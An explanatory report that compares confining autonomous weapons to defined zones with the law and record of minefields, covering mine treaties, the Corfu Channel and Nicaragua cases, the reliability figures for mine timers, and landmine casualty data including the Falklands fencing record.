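# Confining autonomous weapons to defined zones: what mine warfare law and landmine data show

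## What does it mean to confine an autonomous weapon to a zone, and why compare it with a minefield?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some governments, lawyers and humanitarian organisations have proposed that armed forces use such weapons only inside a defined area, or zone, and for a limited time. A commander might, for example, switch on a weapon that for six hours will attack any vehicle matching a stored description inside a square two kilometres on each side. The commander knows what kind of vehicle the weapon will attack, where it may strike and when it should stop, but not which vehicle will set off an attack, exactly when and where, or who will be standing beside it. Supporters of this approach hope that limits on place and time can make up for some of what the commander does not know.

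Armed forces have long experience with a simpler version of the same arrangement, the minefield, which is also an area where a weapon attacks whatever sets it off. Since 1907, states have been writing treaty rules about where mines may be laid, how their users must protect civilians and when the mines must become harmless. These rules have had both good and bad results, and how far those results apply to newer weapons depends on how similar the weapons are to mines.

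### The weapon's test and the law's test

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how sensors trigger an attack. They measure such things as heat, shape, speed or weight, and the weapon attacks when the readings match a pattern called a target profile. In the commander's square, the profile might be the outline and engine heat of one type of armoured carrier.

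Under this definition, an autonomous weapon need not be new or use artificial intelligence. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) includes the rapid-fire guns that most navies use against incoming missiles, and missiles that home in on radar transmitters. The definition excludes a drone that steers itself towards a target a person has already picked, because the machine only navigates. Diplomats negotiating under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) put similar wording into their expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025), and the ICRC (2026), commenting on a later draft, urged them not to narrow it.

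A weapon can match an object to a target profile by measurement, but whether the object is a lawful target depends on law and circumstance, and can change within minutes. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an earlier edition of the same position paper, gives the example of ordinary utility trucks, which soldiers sometimes take over. A weapon set to attack those trucks may also attack similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

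Three rules govern attacks in war:

- Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time.
- Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
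- Under the rule of precautions, they must do everything feasible to check the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

All three assume that somebody knows a fair amount about the particular attack, but the commander in the example has to make the judgement before there is one. In the ICRC's view, the user must therefore be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period. For the square, that means six hours of possible encounters across four square kilometres. A smaller square and a shorter period look attractive because they leave fewer encounters to foresee.

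### Three jobs for one boundary

People who propose a zone often have more than one purpose in mind for it. A boundary can do three jobs:

- limit where the weapon attacks;
- keep civilians out of that place;
- limit how long the danger lasts.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, makes a related distinction: it classes limits on area and duration as controls on the weapon, and the exclusion of civilians as a control on its environment. Live human supervision is a further kind of control. It can allow a person to intervene when a boundary is failing, but it is not itself a boundary.

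The separation matters because each job needs different equipment and different people, and success at one is no evidence of success at another. For example, a weapon that never strikes outside the square where it is permitted to attack could still kill a farmer who drives in along an unwatched track, in a vehicle whose outline and heat happen to fit the target profile.

Soldiers on every road and track could keep all civilians out of the square, but this would not protect people outside it if the weapon struck beyond the line. For example, if the weapon works out its position from satellite signals, an enemy transmitter could feed it false ones and cause it to hit a lorry half a kilometre outside the square.

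Suppose instead that both arrangements hold until the sixth hour, but the weapon then fails to shut down as planned. The soldiers go home and the farmer's neighbours return to their fields while the weapon is still active. Even a perfect timer would not have helped the farmer in hour three, when the weapon was meant to be running.

The jobs do depend on one another, though. A platoon can hold a few roadblocks for six hours but not for six years. A weapon that stays dangerous for longer than planned therefore also makes it harder to keep civilians away, and much of the trouble with mines begins this way.

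### How mines find their victims

A mine is an explosive charge with a fuze, the part that sets off the charge. Some mines explode only when a soldier sends a command, but the ones relevant to autonomous weapons explode when a victim presses on the fuze, pulls it or comes near.

An antipersonnel mine explodes at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A footstep or a tug on a tripwire is enough to set it off, and a child may trigger it as easily as a soldier. The states that joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty have given up these mines entirely.

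An anti-vehicle mine responds to a heavier or more specific signal, and states may still use it, within limits. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, describes the PARM, a German Cold War model that stands on a tripod beside the road. A sensor measures the light passing through a thin fibre-optic cable that runs from the mine. A car can cross the cable safely, but a tank squeezes it hard enough to dim the light or cuts it with its tracks, and the mine then fires an armour-piercing warhead sideways into the vehicle. This target profile is crude, and Sauer points out that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might press hard enough on one spot to set the mine off.

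Naval mines work on the same principle. The contact mines that states regulated in 1907 exploded when a ship's hull struck them, even if it was a merchant ship, which is why the negotiators gave the safety of peaceful shipping as their reason for acting. Later designs could respond to other signals that a ship gives off.

### Does a mine select its target?

The ICRC calls mines that their victims set off "rudimentary autonomous weapons". They sense something, and they apply force without anybody stepping in.

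Sauer disagrees, at least about the simplest mines. He argues that an antipersonnel mine on a tripwire is only ever off or on and does not select anything, so it has no autonomy in choosing targets. He accepts that anti-tank mines with sensors do have some autonomy, "albeit crude".

The disagreement is about what "select" means. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) pointed out early on, in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that land and sea mines fit the usual definition if "select" means merely "triggered", but not if it means choosing among possible targets. Anderson and colleagues, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, then set mines aside and wrote about systems built to choose targets.

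Sauer's distinction is hard to maintain where he draws it, because the PARM and a tripwire both have a threshold. The PARM fires when something presses hard enough on its cable, and a tripwire mine fires when something pulls the wire hard enough to release the firing pin. They differ in how well the threshold separates lawful from unlawful targets. The PARM's does so roughly, since most things as heavy as a tank are tanks, but no tripwire setting can distinguish a soldier from a child. This looks like a difference of degree, which fits the proposal by Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, to treat autonomy as a sliding scale. They also object, with some justice, that a definition wide enough to include both landmines and missile interceptors is too broad for most practical purposes.

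A weapon can be fully autonomous even if a commander can turn it on and off. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on these weapons, describes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set location. The entry classes the gun as fully autonomous because, while it is on, it finds and attacks targets on its own.

How well a weapon tells targets apart matters more for judging zones than what the weapon is called. The worse it is at this, the more its user depends on the boundary. A tripwire mine has almost no ability to tell targets apart, so protecting civilians depends nearly entirely on their staying out. Minefields therefore give an unusually direct test of how well a boundary works by itself. A weapon with better sensors might do less harm even if civilians crossed its boundary just as often.

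### Where the comparison holds and where it gives way

Mines and autonomous weapons confined to a zone are alike in how an attack happens. The victim triggers it by stepping, driving or sailing within the sensor's reach, and the user makes the decision in advance, without seeing the target. Boulanin and colleagues describe the result as a distance in time, space and understanding between the human decision and its consequences. They note that hours, days, weeks or even months may pass between activation and attack.

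Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon system begins. One view is that it begins when the system selects its target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, because from then on anyone or anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger. They support this by comparing the weapon to a mine, citing a 1982 survey by an international society of military lawyers, whose members generally felt that a mine, once laid, is an attack on anyone it directly endangers.

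The first difference is movement. A mine is supposed to stay where its user put it, so the edge of a minefield is a line on the ground that people can fence. A weapon that flies or drives needs a geofence, a boundary stored in software that the machine checks against its own estimated position. A person walking towards a geofence can't see it unless the armed force also marks the ground. Lundgren and Wood treat the ability to move as separate from autonomy, and the sentry gun supports this distinction because it selects its own targets but never leaves its post.

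Active search changes the risk to anyone who enters the zone. A buried pressure mine explodes under whatever steps on it, so a lucky person can walk through a minefield unhurt. A weapon patrolling the commander's square may find a matching vehicle anywhere in its four million square metres. But such a weapon carries a limited number of warheads, whereas a large minefield may contain thousands of mines.

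Newer autonomous weapons have the advantage that an operator may be able to recall them, whereas somebody has to go and find a simple buried mine. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons other than mines in real time and can intervene, and most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. However, some mines can also be controlled remotely. Sauer reports that the Baltic states, Finland and Poland are planning defensive lines around anti-vehicle mines that their forces can map, network and switch off from a distance. He also asks what such a mine should do if it loses its radio link, including whether it should disable itself. The same question arises for a flying weapon that loses contact with its operator.

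A target profile held in software can also change and improve, whereas a mechanical fuze responds to the same footstep for as long as it works. Sauer imagines a successor to the PARM that fires only at something as heavy as a tank that also looks, sounds and gives off heat like a Russian T-72. If it worked, it would be a better mine. But he notes that engineers would have to decide whether one false alarm in a million is good enough, and that an enemy might trick a mine that relied on its camera alone into firing at a minivan. The ICRC worries more about systems that go on learning after activation, because their users may no longer be able to predict what will set them off. It also wants a new legal review whenever a software change affects how a weapon selects or attacks its targets.

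So the lessons of minefields will apply only partly to autonomous weapons. Because these weapons move and search for targets, they should be harder to keep inside a zone than mines are. Being able to recall them and give them better target profiles might make it easier to end the danger and to spare people who stray into the zone.

The danger to civilians from both kinds of weapon can change over time. A commander may find no civilians in a square at noon, but by evening the front may have moved, a road may have reopened and families may be driving home. The ICRC expects such changes to be more likely and larger when the area is bigger, the operation is longer and the situation changes faster. Some of this can happen within six hours. Minefields have been exposed to such changes for decades, while signs fell down, fences disappeared and the people who knew where the edges were moved away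 or died. Their record can help show whether limits in space hold over time.

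## What does mine law require of a minefield's boundaries and lifespan?

The first treaty limits on mines applied at sea, where minefields cannot be fenced. In 1907, states agreed a convention at The Hague on automatic contact mines. In its preamble, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's historical documents, they conceded that they could not yet forbid these mines and chose to restrict them instead.

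### Hague Convention VIII

A drifting mine has no fixed position to mark on a chart, so the convention's negotiators required it to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. An anchored mine may stay dangerous for much longer, but it must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its moorings.

Mine law allows an anchored mine to stay armed only while it remains where its user put it. If it breaks loose, it must disarm itself. The designer of a flying weapon might want it to do the same at the edge of a geofence. This is easier to achieve with a mine, which does not have to measure its position and only has to react when its cable breaks.

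The obligations for anchored mines that stay in place are less strict. Warring states must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and "do their utmost" to make the mines harmless within a limited time, which the convention does not specify. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones to ship owners and, through diplomats, to governments, but they may wait until "military exigencies permit". A navy that is still watching a minefield could therefore leave it unannounced without breaking the rule on notices, even if a merchant ship sailed into it. The navy would still have to take every possible precaution to protect the ship, such as using a patrol boat to turn it back. A neutral state that mines its own coast must give notice in advance.

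After the war, each power must do its utmost to remove its own mines. If it anchored some off the enemy's coast, it must tell the enemy where they are, and the enemy must clear its own waters.

A navy could avoid many of these rules. The convention bans mining an enemy's ports only when the "sole object" is to intercept commercial shipping, so the ban doesn't apply if the navy also has a military purpose. States with older mines promised to convert them as soon as possible, but without a deadline. The convention also applies only if every country fighting the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an academic article on the treaty's history, says that this and other conditions have kept the convention from ever strictly applying in a war. According to the article, the convention also covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which respond to signals such as a ship's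 magnetism or sound. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because they generally follow them as law.

### The duty to warn

Two judgments of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, made part of the 1907 convention binding regardless of which states have joined it.

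On 22 October 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing crew members. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, and they did not need to establish who had laid them. Their experts estimated that the minelayers would have spent two to two and a half hours within sight of Albanian lookouts, at times about 500 metres from the shore. Albania therefore had to notify shipping in general of the minefield and warn the ships approaching it. The judges based these duties mainly on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", rather than on Hague Convention VIII, which applies only in wartime.

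The judges treated the duty to notify shipping in general separately from the duty to warn approaching ships because a general notice takes longer. If somebody had laid the mines only the night before, that notice might have come too late. But an Albanian lookout reported the warships at about 13:00, and the first explosion came at 14:53 or 14:55. Albania had almost two hours to signal to them and did nothing. This matters to anyone planning a zone because the duty to warn fell on a state that knew of the danger and could reach the people heading for it, whether or not it had created the danger.

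The second judgment, *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), concerned mines that people paid by a United States government agency laid in or near three Nicaraguan ports in early 1984. The explosions injured people and damaged property, and the US government gave shipping no official warning before or afterwards. The Court could not apply multilateral treaties because the United States had excluded them when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction. It still held that a state breaches the principles behind the 1907 convention if it mines waters where other states' ships have a right to pass and gives no warning at all. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, the judges found by fourteen votes to one that failing to make the mines known broke customary law. Two of the fourteen, Judges Schwebel and Jennings, had voted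 against the finding that laying the mines was itself unlawful.

Both cases involved complete silence, so they leave open how early or how precise a warning must be.

### From the 1980 protocol to the 1996 rules

States were slow to require fences and signs around minefields on land. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1980), or Protocol II to the CCW, mentions them only as examples. A force laying mines by hand in a town, away from the fighting, had to either place them on or close to an enemy military objective or take some measure to protect civilians, "for example" warning signs, sentries, warnings or fences. Outside populated areas, it had only general duties, such as taking feasible precautions.

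The 1980 rules on records and lifespan were loose too. Armies had to record the location of "pre-planned" minefields but only "endeavour" to record the rest, which would include mines laid in a hurry. Remotely delivered mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter, needed either an accurate record of their location or a mechanism to neutralise them. The protocol gave no figure for how reliable the mechanism had to be. After the fighting, the parties had to try to agree on removal, but had no firm duty to remove anything.

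States revised these rules in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says that the amended version entered into force on 3 December 1998 and that the original still binds a limited number of states that have not accepted the new one. The amended rules also cover civil wars, where they bind each side. They do not apply to anti-ship mines.

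A mine attacks where it lies, so the limit on where it may attack is a limit on where soldiers may put it. Under Article 3, a force uses mines indiscriminately if:

- it does not place them on a military objective or direct them against one;
- it delivers them by a method that cannot be directed at a specific military objective;
- it can expect them to breach the rule of proportionality.

If the force doubts whether a house or school is contributing to the enemy's military action, it must presume that the building is not. It also may not treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one, which would let it mine the streets between them. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a legal comment that proposes similar rules for autonomous weapons, interprets these provisions as spatial limits on a commander's choice.

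### A guarded perimeter or a timer

Article 5 of Amended Protocol II contains the fullest version of a bounded minefield. It covers antipersonnel mines other than remotely delivered ones, which mostly means mines that soldiers lay by hand. It also includes mines thrown from a launcher on land less than 500 metres away. A force that uses such mines without timers must do four things:

- mark the edge of the area with distinct and durable signs that a person about to enter can see;
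- have military personnel monitor the area;
- protect it with fencing or other means, "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians";
- clear the mines before abandoning the area, or hand it over to another state's forces that accept the same duties, including clearance.

The third duty is to keep civilians out, so a force that has put up a good fence has still not complied if farmers keep cutting the wire to graze their goats. The force must then mend the fence, post more soldiers or find some other way to exclude them. It must also take all feasible measures to stop people from removing, defacing or hiding the markers.

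But Article 5 lets the force lay mines without any of these four protections if the mines have timers that meet the standards in the protocol's Technical Annex. The UNODA overview describes the same choice between a marked and protected minefield and mines that disarm themselves. The treaty thus lets an army replace one of a boundary's three jobs, keeping civilians out, with another, limiting how long the danger lasts.

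That exchange makes sense if the main worry is a child who steps on a mine ten years after a war, but it does much less for one who crosses the field in the second week, when a timed mine is as dangerous as any other. During that period, civilians rely on the general duties in Article 3, which leave much to the commander's judgement. The force must give effective advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit", and must take all feasible precautions. When deciding what is feasible, it has to consider the short- and long-term effect on local people, possible measures such as fences and signs, the alternatives to mines, and how long it needs the minefield.

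The option with a perimeter has no time limit. After active hostilities end, Article 10 requires the party in control of the ground to clear, remove, destroy "or maintain" its minefields. An army may therefore keep a fenced and guarded minefield for decades if it is willing to keep soldiers there. How long the minefield lasts then depends on how well the guard, the fence and the signs last, which has been documented.

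### When the soldiers cannot stay

Armies often lay mines where they expect an attack, and these are the places they are most likely to lose. Article 5 therefore excuses a force from marking, fencing, monitoring and clearing if enemy military action forces it to give up control of the area. It also excuses the force when direct enemy action makes compliance impossible, for example when shellfire keeps patrols away from the fence. If the force regains the area, its duties resume.

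The exception does not cover a retreat that the army chooses for its own convenience. An army that decides to shorten its line has to clear the mines first or hand the area over to another state's forces. Whether a retreat was chosen or forced will often be open to dispute, and the protocol names nobody to settle the question on the spot.

The enemy force that captures the area must, "to the maximum extent feasible", maintain the protections or set them up itself. It may have to do so without a map, because the side that laid the mines need not share its records until active hostilities have ended. The boundary is weakest at this point, because the force now in control may have to locate it after the people who knew where it was have left.

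Article 5 also has an exception for directional charges, which stand on or above the ground and throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may use them with tripwires for up to 72 hours without a marked and fenced perimeter if the charges are in immediate proximity to the unit that placed them and military personnel monitor the area to keep civilians out. Soldiers must still clear the charges before leaving.

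This is the closest mine law comes to the commander's six-hour square. The period is short, and soldiers on site replace a fence. But the negotiators allowed this only for a weapon that points in one direction, with its unit close by. A unit can watch the ground in front of a tripwire far more easily than it can watch four square kilometres.

### Timers and the reliability figures

Article 6 prohibits remotely delivered antipersonnel mines unless they meet the annex's standards for self-destruction and self-deactivation, and a perimeter does not replace this requirement. This is presumably because forces cannot fence ground in advance when they scatter mines by rocket, often behind enemy lines.

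Each of these mines must have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up after a set time, and a back-up self-deactivation feature, which disables it when a part it needs, such as its battery, is irreversibly exhausted. Self-destruction depends on a mechanism working on the set day, whereas a battery runs down whether or not anything else works.

The annex allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid. With both mechanisms combined, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

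Suppose that an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them arm themselves. At day 30, up to 1,000 may remain. At day 120, up to 10 may still work. If the first mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000. Let *b* be the share of these leftover mines that still work at day 120. Then:

0.10 × *b* ≤ 0.001, so *b* ≤ 0.01

The back-up may therefore fail in at most one case in 100. The annex does not state this rate separately, and the rate depends on how well the first mechanism performs. If only 2% of the mines fail to self-destruct, 200 remain, and the back-up could fail in 5% of those while leaving no more than 10 working mines.

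The 1% has to hold among mines whose first mechanism has already failed, which may be harder than meeting it among all mines. For instance, a hard landing might stop the timer circuit and also reduce the drain on the battery, so that the mine stays active for longer than its designers planned. A manufacturer that tested the battery only in undamaged mines would miss this.

The figures also leave out several things that matter to people living nearby:

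- **The time in between.** The annex sets no limit between day 30 and day 120, so all 1,000 leftover mines could remain live for those 90 days. That adds up to 90,000 days of danger from individual mines. Ten mines that went on working for 25 years would add slightly more, at 91,250.
- **Mines that no longer work.** A mine with a dead battery does not count as functioning, but it still contains explosive. A clearance team that finds one cannot safely assume that it is among the 990 and not among the 10, so it has to treat all of them as live.
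- **Mines that never armed.** Both figures refer to "activated" mines. If some fail to arm when they land, they fall outside the calculation, although somebody still has to remove them.

These are also standards for how manufacturers design and build mines. The annex prescribes no test, sample size or inspector, and it doesn't show whether real mines have met the figures. States could also put off compliance for mines they already had until as late as December 2007, nine years after the protocol entered into force. During that time, their remotely delivered antipersonnel mines needed only one of the two mechanisms.

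The original 1980 protocol accepted a neutralising mechanism operated by remote control. The 1996 definitions of self-destruction, self-neutralization and self-deactivation cover only automatic mechanisms. An army may still add a radio switch, but it does not count towards the standard. A mine that has lost contact with its owners should therefore still expire, which is one answer to Sauer's question about networked mines that lose their link.

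### Signs, records and clearance

Under the annex, a triangular sign must measure at least 28 by 20 centimetres and a square one at least 15 centimetres on each side. Signs must be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border. They carry a standard symbol or another one that local people will recognise as a mark of danger. They should also show the word "mines" in one of the six official languages of the CCW and in the local language or languages. The annex gives no fixed distance between signs, but they have to be close enough together for a civilian approaching from any direction to see one, so a wood needs more of them than an open field.

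These signs work only if people see and understand them in time. A reflecting border helps a driver with headlights more than someone walking at night without a torch.

Signs protect people about to enter a minefield, but those who later have to find the mines need records. For a minefield laid by hand, the records must show the perimeter and extent and fix the location by at least two reference points, where the 1980 rules required one. They must also list the type and number of mines, how and when they were laid, the type of fuze, how long the mines last, and any device that sets them off if someone tampers with them. Where feasible, the records show the exact position of each mine, although for mines in rows the position of the row is enough.

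For scattered mines, the army records only an estimated area, normally by its corner points, along with the number and type of mines, the date and time, and the self-destruction periods. It must mark the area on the ground "when feasible" and at the earliest opportunity. Because the recorded edge is an estimate, a villager standing just outside it may still be inside the minefield.

The parties must keep these records and use them to protect civilians without delay after active hostilities end. They must also give the other side and the UN Secretary-General the records for areas they no longer control. But while one side's troops remain in the other's territory, either party may withhold this information as far as its security requires. A long occupation could therefore delay the handover for years after the fighting ends.

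The party that controls the ground is responsible for clearing mines, even if another army laid them and has since left. That army must provide technical and material help if the party in control allows it. To make clearance possible, the protocol prohibits antipersonnel mines that common detection equipment cannot find. Each must give a signal at least as strong as that of a single 8-gram piece of iron. The protocol also prohibits any mine that a common mine detector would set off during normal use.

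### Weaker rules for anti-vehicle mines

Most of the firm requirements in Amended Protocol II apply only to antipersonnel mines. The table sets out the difference.

| Type of mine | Marking, fencing and monitoring | Timers | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel, laid by hand | Required, unless the mines have timers that meet the annex | Required, unless the mines are inside a guarded perimeter | Required |
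| Antipersonnel, remotely delivered | Marking on the ground when feasible | Always required, with the 30-day and 120-day figures | Required |
| Anti-vehicle, laid by hand | No specific requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Anti-vehicle, remotely delivered | Marking on the ground when feasible | Required "to the extent feasible", with no figures | No requirement |

The general rules still require an army that lays anti-vehicle mines by hand to place them against military objectives, take feasible precautions, warn civilians when circumstances permit, keep records and deal with the mines after the fighting. But the army has no specific duty to fence or mark the mines during the fighting, and they need not contain enough metal for a detector to find.

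Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need timers only "to the extent feasible", so an army that considers timers impractical may scatter the mines without them. If it does fit timers, the back-up has to stop the mine from working once it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which the army placed it. The army itself judges when that point comes, and outsiders cannot measure it as they could measure 120 days.

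One argument for treating anti-vehicle mines more leniently is their narrower target profile, but a family on a heavily loaded tractor or in a bus can still set one off. If a narrower profile justifies looser rules on boundaries, an armed force could make the same argument for an autonomous weapon that attacks only vehicles, including the one in the commander's square. The protocol's strictest rules would then be a poor guide to what states would accept for such a weapon, and its vaguer rules for anti-vehicle mines might be a better one.

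### The Mine Ban Treaty: a fence until clearance

In 1997, many states went further by adopting the Mine Ban Treaty, formally the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* of antipersonnel mines. Its members commit "never under any circumstances" to use these mines. The ban applies even to mines that are fenced in or have timers that meet every figure in the 1996 annex. Members may keep only a small number for training and research in detection, clearance and destruction.

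Amended Protocol II defines anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" for a person to set off, which lets a state argue that a mine has some other main purpose. The 1997 negotiators also dropped "primarily" from the definition, but they still left out anti-vehicle mines, including those with anti-handling devices that explode when somebody tries to move them.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the ban, the last of them on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. A state that is outside the ban but has joined Amended Protocol II must again choose between a guarded perimeter and a timer when it uses antipersonnel mines.

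Perimeters still matter for the remaining members because of the mines already in the ground. Under Article 5 of the Mine Ban Treaty, each state must destroy all antipersonnel mines in areas under its jurisdiction or control as soon as possible, and within ten years of the treaty's entry into force for that state. Until then, it must ensure as soon as possible that these areas are "perimeter-marked, monitored and protected by fencing or other means" to keep civilians out. It must also report what it has done to warn the population.

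Much of this wording comes from the 1996 protocol, and the signs must meet at least that protocol's standard. But a state can no longer use the perimeter to justify keeping the mines. It must also try to identify every area known or suspected to contain antipersonnel mines, whoever laid them, so it may have to fence ground for which it has no records.

A state that cannot finish clearing its mines in ten years may ask the other members for up to ten more, and they decide by a majority of those present and voting. The state has to explain the delay and describe its humanitarian, social, economic and environmental consequences. The treaty does not limit the number of extensions. A temporary fence may therefore have to keep people out for twenty years or longer.

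## Do marked and fenced minefields keep civilians out over the years?

In 2025, 32 members of the Mine Ban Treaty still had deadlines for clearing antipersonnel mines, and 26 of them had been working towards completion for 20 years or more, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). A fence that keeps a farming family out at first may no longer do so after 20 years, when the posts have rotted and the family needs more land.

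The best evidence on how well minefield boundaries keep civilians out over time comes from individual minefields. Annual worldwide casualty totals mostly measure something other than how well boundaries work.

### Casualties and clearance worldwide

The Monitor is the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of organisations. Its annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, counts the people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war. Explosive remnants are shells, grenades, bombs and other munitions that failed to explode or were abandoned.

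The 2026 *Landmine Monitor* came out on 24 November. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by a British mine-clearance charity, reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, gives a more detailed breakdown. The clearance figures in the table come from a separate annual survey, *Clearing the Mines*, which MAG summarised in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) and *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025).

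| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded casualties | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| Killed | 1,945 | 1,955 |
| Injured | 4,325 | 4,930 |
| Civilians, where status is known | 90% | 84% |
| Children among civilian casualties, where age is known | 46% | 50% |
| Mined land cleared | 175.39 km² | 162.88 km² |
| Antipersonnel mines destroyed | 131,190 | 115,453 |

The killed and injured add up to slightly less than the totals, because researchers could not establish whether some of the people survived.

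Myanmar had 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria had 1,602, together half of the total, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely, and nearly two thirds of townships now have some contamination. Much of the harm there probably comes from mines laid recently in the continuing war rather than from old minefields whose fences gave way.

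In 2024, improvised mines, which armed groups build and victims set off, caused 2,077 casualties, or 33% of the total. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, or 25%, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. The other 42% involved anti-vehicle mines, explosive remnants and devices that researchers could not classify.

The area cleared of mines fell by 7% in 2025, and Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of the total, so most affected countries cleared very little marked land. Croatia finished its clearance after almost 30 years. *Landmine Monitor* also found a fall from the year before, but its total for 2025 is much higher, at 388.3 square kilometres in just 22 countries that belong to the treaty. The two surveys must use different definitions or sources, since the higher total covers fewer countries.

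### Why the totals cannot grade a fence

We can't calculate a failure rate for marked minefields from these numbers, because the published totals do not separate fenced sites from unfenced ones. They include both a farmer who climbed a fence and a child who picked up an unexploded grenade in a street with no warning signs. Armed groups seldom mark the improvised mines they lay, so a large share of the casualties happened where no boundary was marked.

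The counts are also incomplete, to widely varying degrees. *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), which the Monitor released in June 2026, gave 745 casualties for Myanmar, all from a single source, the UN children's agency. By November the researchers had added other sources, and the number was two and a half times as high. For Nigeria, the early count was 296, while the government had reported 577. A third of the incidents in the UN data behind the government's number turned out to involve airstrikes and artillery, which the Monitor doesn't count. So even a careful reader of these reports could mistake better record-keeping or a wider definition for an increase in danger.

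A more basic problem is that the totals multiply together two things that need separating:

casualties per year = people who enter per year × chance that an entry ends in death or injury

A fence can reduce only the first number on the right. The second depends on how many mines there are, how sensitive they are and where people walk. If a minefield causes no casualties in ten years, the fence may work well, or nobody may live nearby, or several people may have walked through and been lucky. Telling these apart requires a record of who got in, including those who came out unhurt. The authorities in the Falkland Islands kept such a record.

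### The Falkland Islands, 1982 to 2020

In 1982, Argentina and the United Kingdom fought a war over the Falklands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Argentina later told the United Nations that its forces had brought about 20,000 antipersonnel and 5,000 anti-vehicle mines to the islands. British soldiers began clearing the mines as soon as the fighting ended, with help from Argentine soldiers, who also handed over what records they had.

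Three of the British soldiers were seriously injured within weeks, and two more were hurt in 1983. As UKOTA's *Falkland Islands Officially Declared Mine Free on November 14 2020* (2020) explains, the government then decided to fence off every suspect area and wait for safer methods.

The wait lasted until 2009. The UK Government's *UK Declaration of Completion of implementation of Article 5 of the Convention* describes the precautions taken in the meantime. Livestock-proof fences with signs on them surrounded the mined areas. A bomb-disposal unit stationed on the islands checked them regularly and used a remote-controlled vehicle to destroy mines that surfaced. Islanders and soldiers received training about the danger. From 1989, it was a crime to enter a minefield deliberately, cut its fence, remove or hide a sign, or drive an animal in. In October 2002, a court fined one islander £1,000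 for entering a minefield at Goose Green, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*.

Teams cleared the 122 areas between 2009 and November 2020, at a cost of £44 million. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Falkland Islands_Malvinas* (2021), there were no reported civilian deaths or injuries from mines in the 38 years from the war to the end of clearance.

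This is about as good a result as a fence could have, but people did get in. *Infringement of Falkland Island minefields from January 2000*, a log published by the British disarmament group Article 36, lists 23 people up to October 2011, including six locals and 15 foreign fishermen or tourists. With around 120 fenced areas over nearly 12 years, that is about one known entry per area every 60 years. The true rate could be higher, because anyone who slipped in and out unseen would not be in the log. It could also be a little lower, because two of the 23 were fishermen who had jumped overboard, and searchers only thought they were heading towards a minefield.

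In the best-documented entry, on 6 December 2008, three people from a Belgian yacht landed on the beach at Kidney Cove, inside a known minefield. MercoPress' *Lucky minefield incident for landing crew in Falklands* (2008) quotes Dave Eynon, who ran a local marine company and happened to be sailing past. He knew the cove well, noticed a shape on the beach "that wouldn't normally be there" and radioed for help. All three got out safely. They had come by sea, so a fence on the landward side could not have kept them out.

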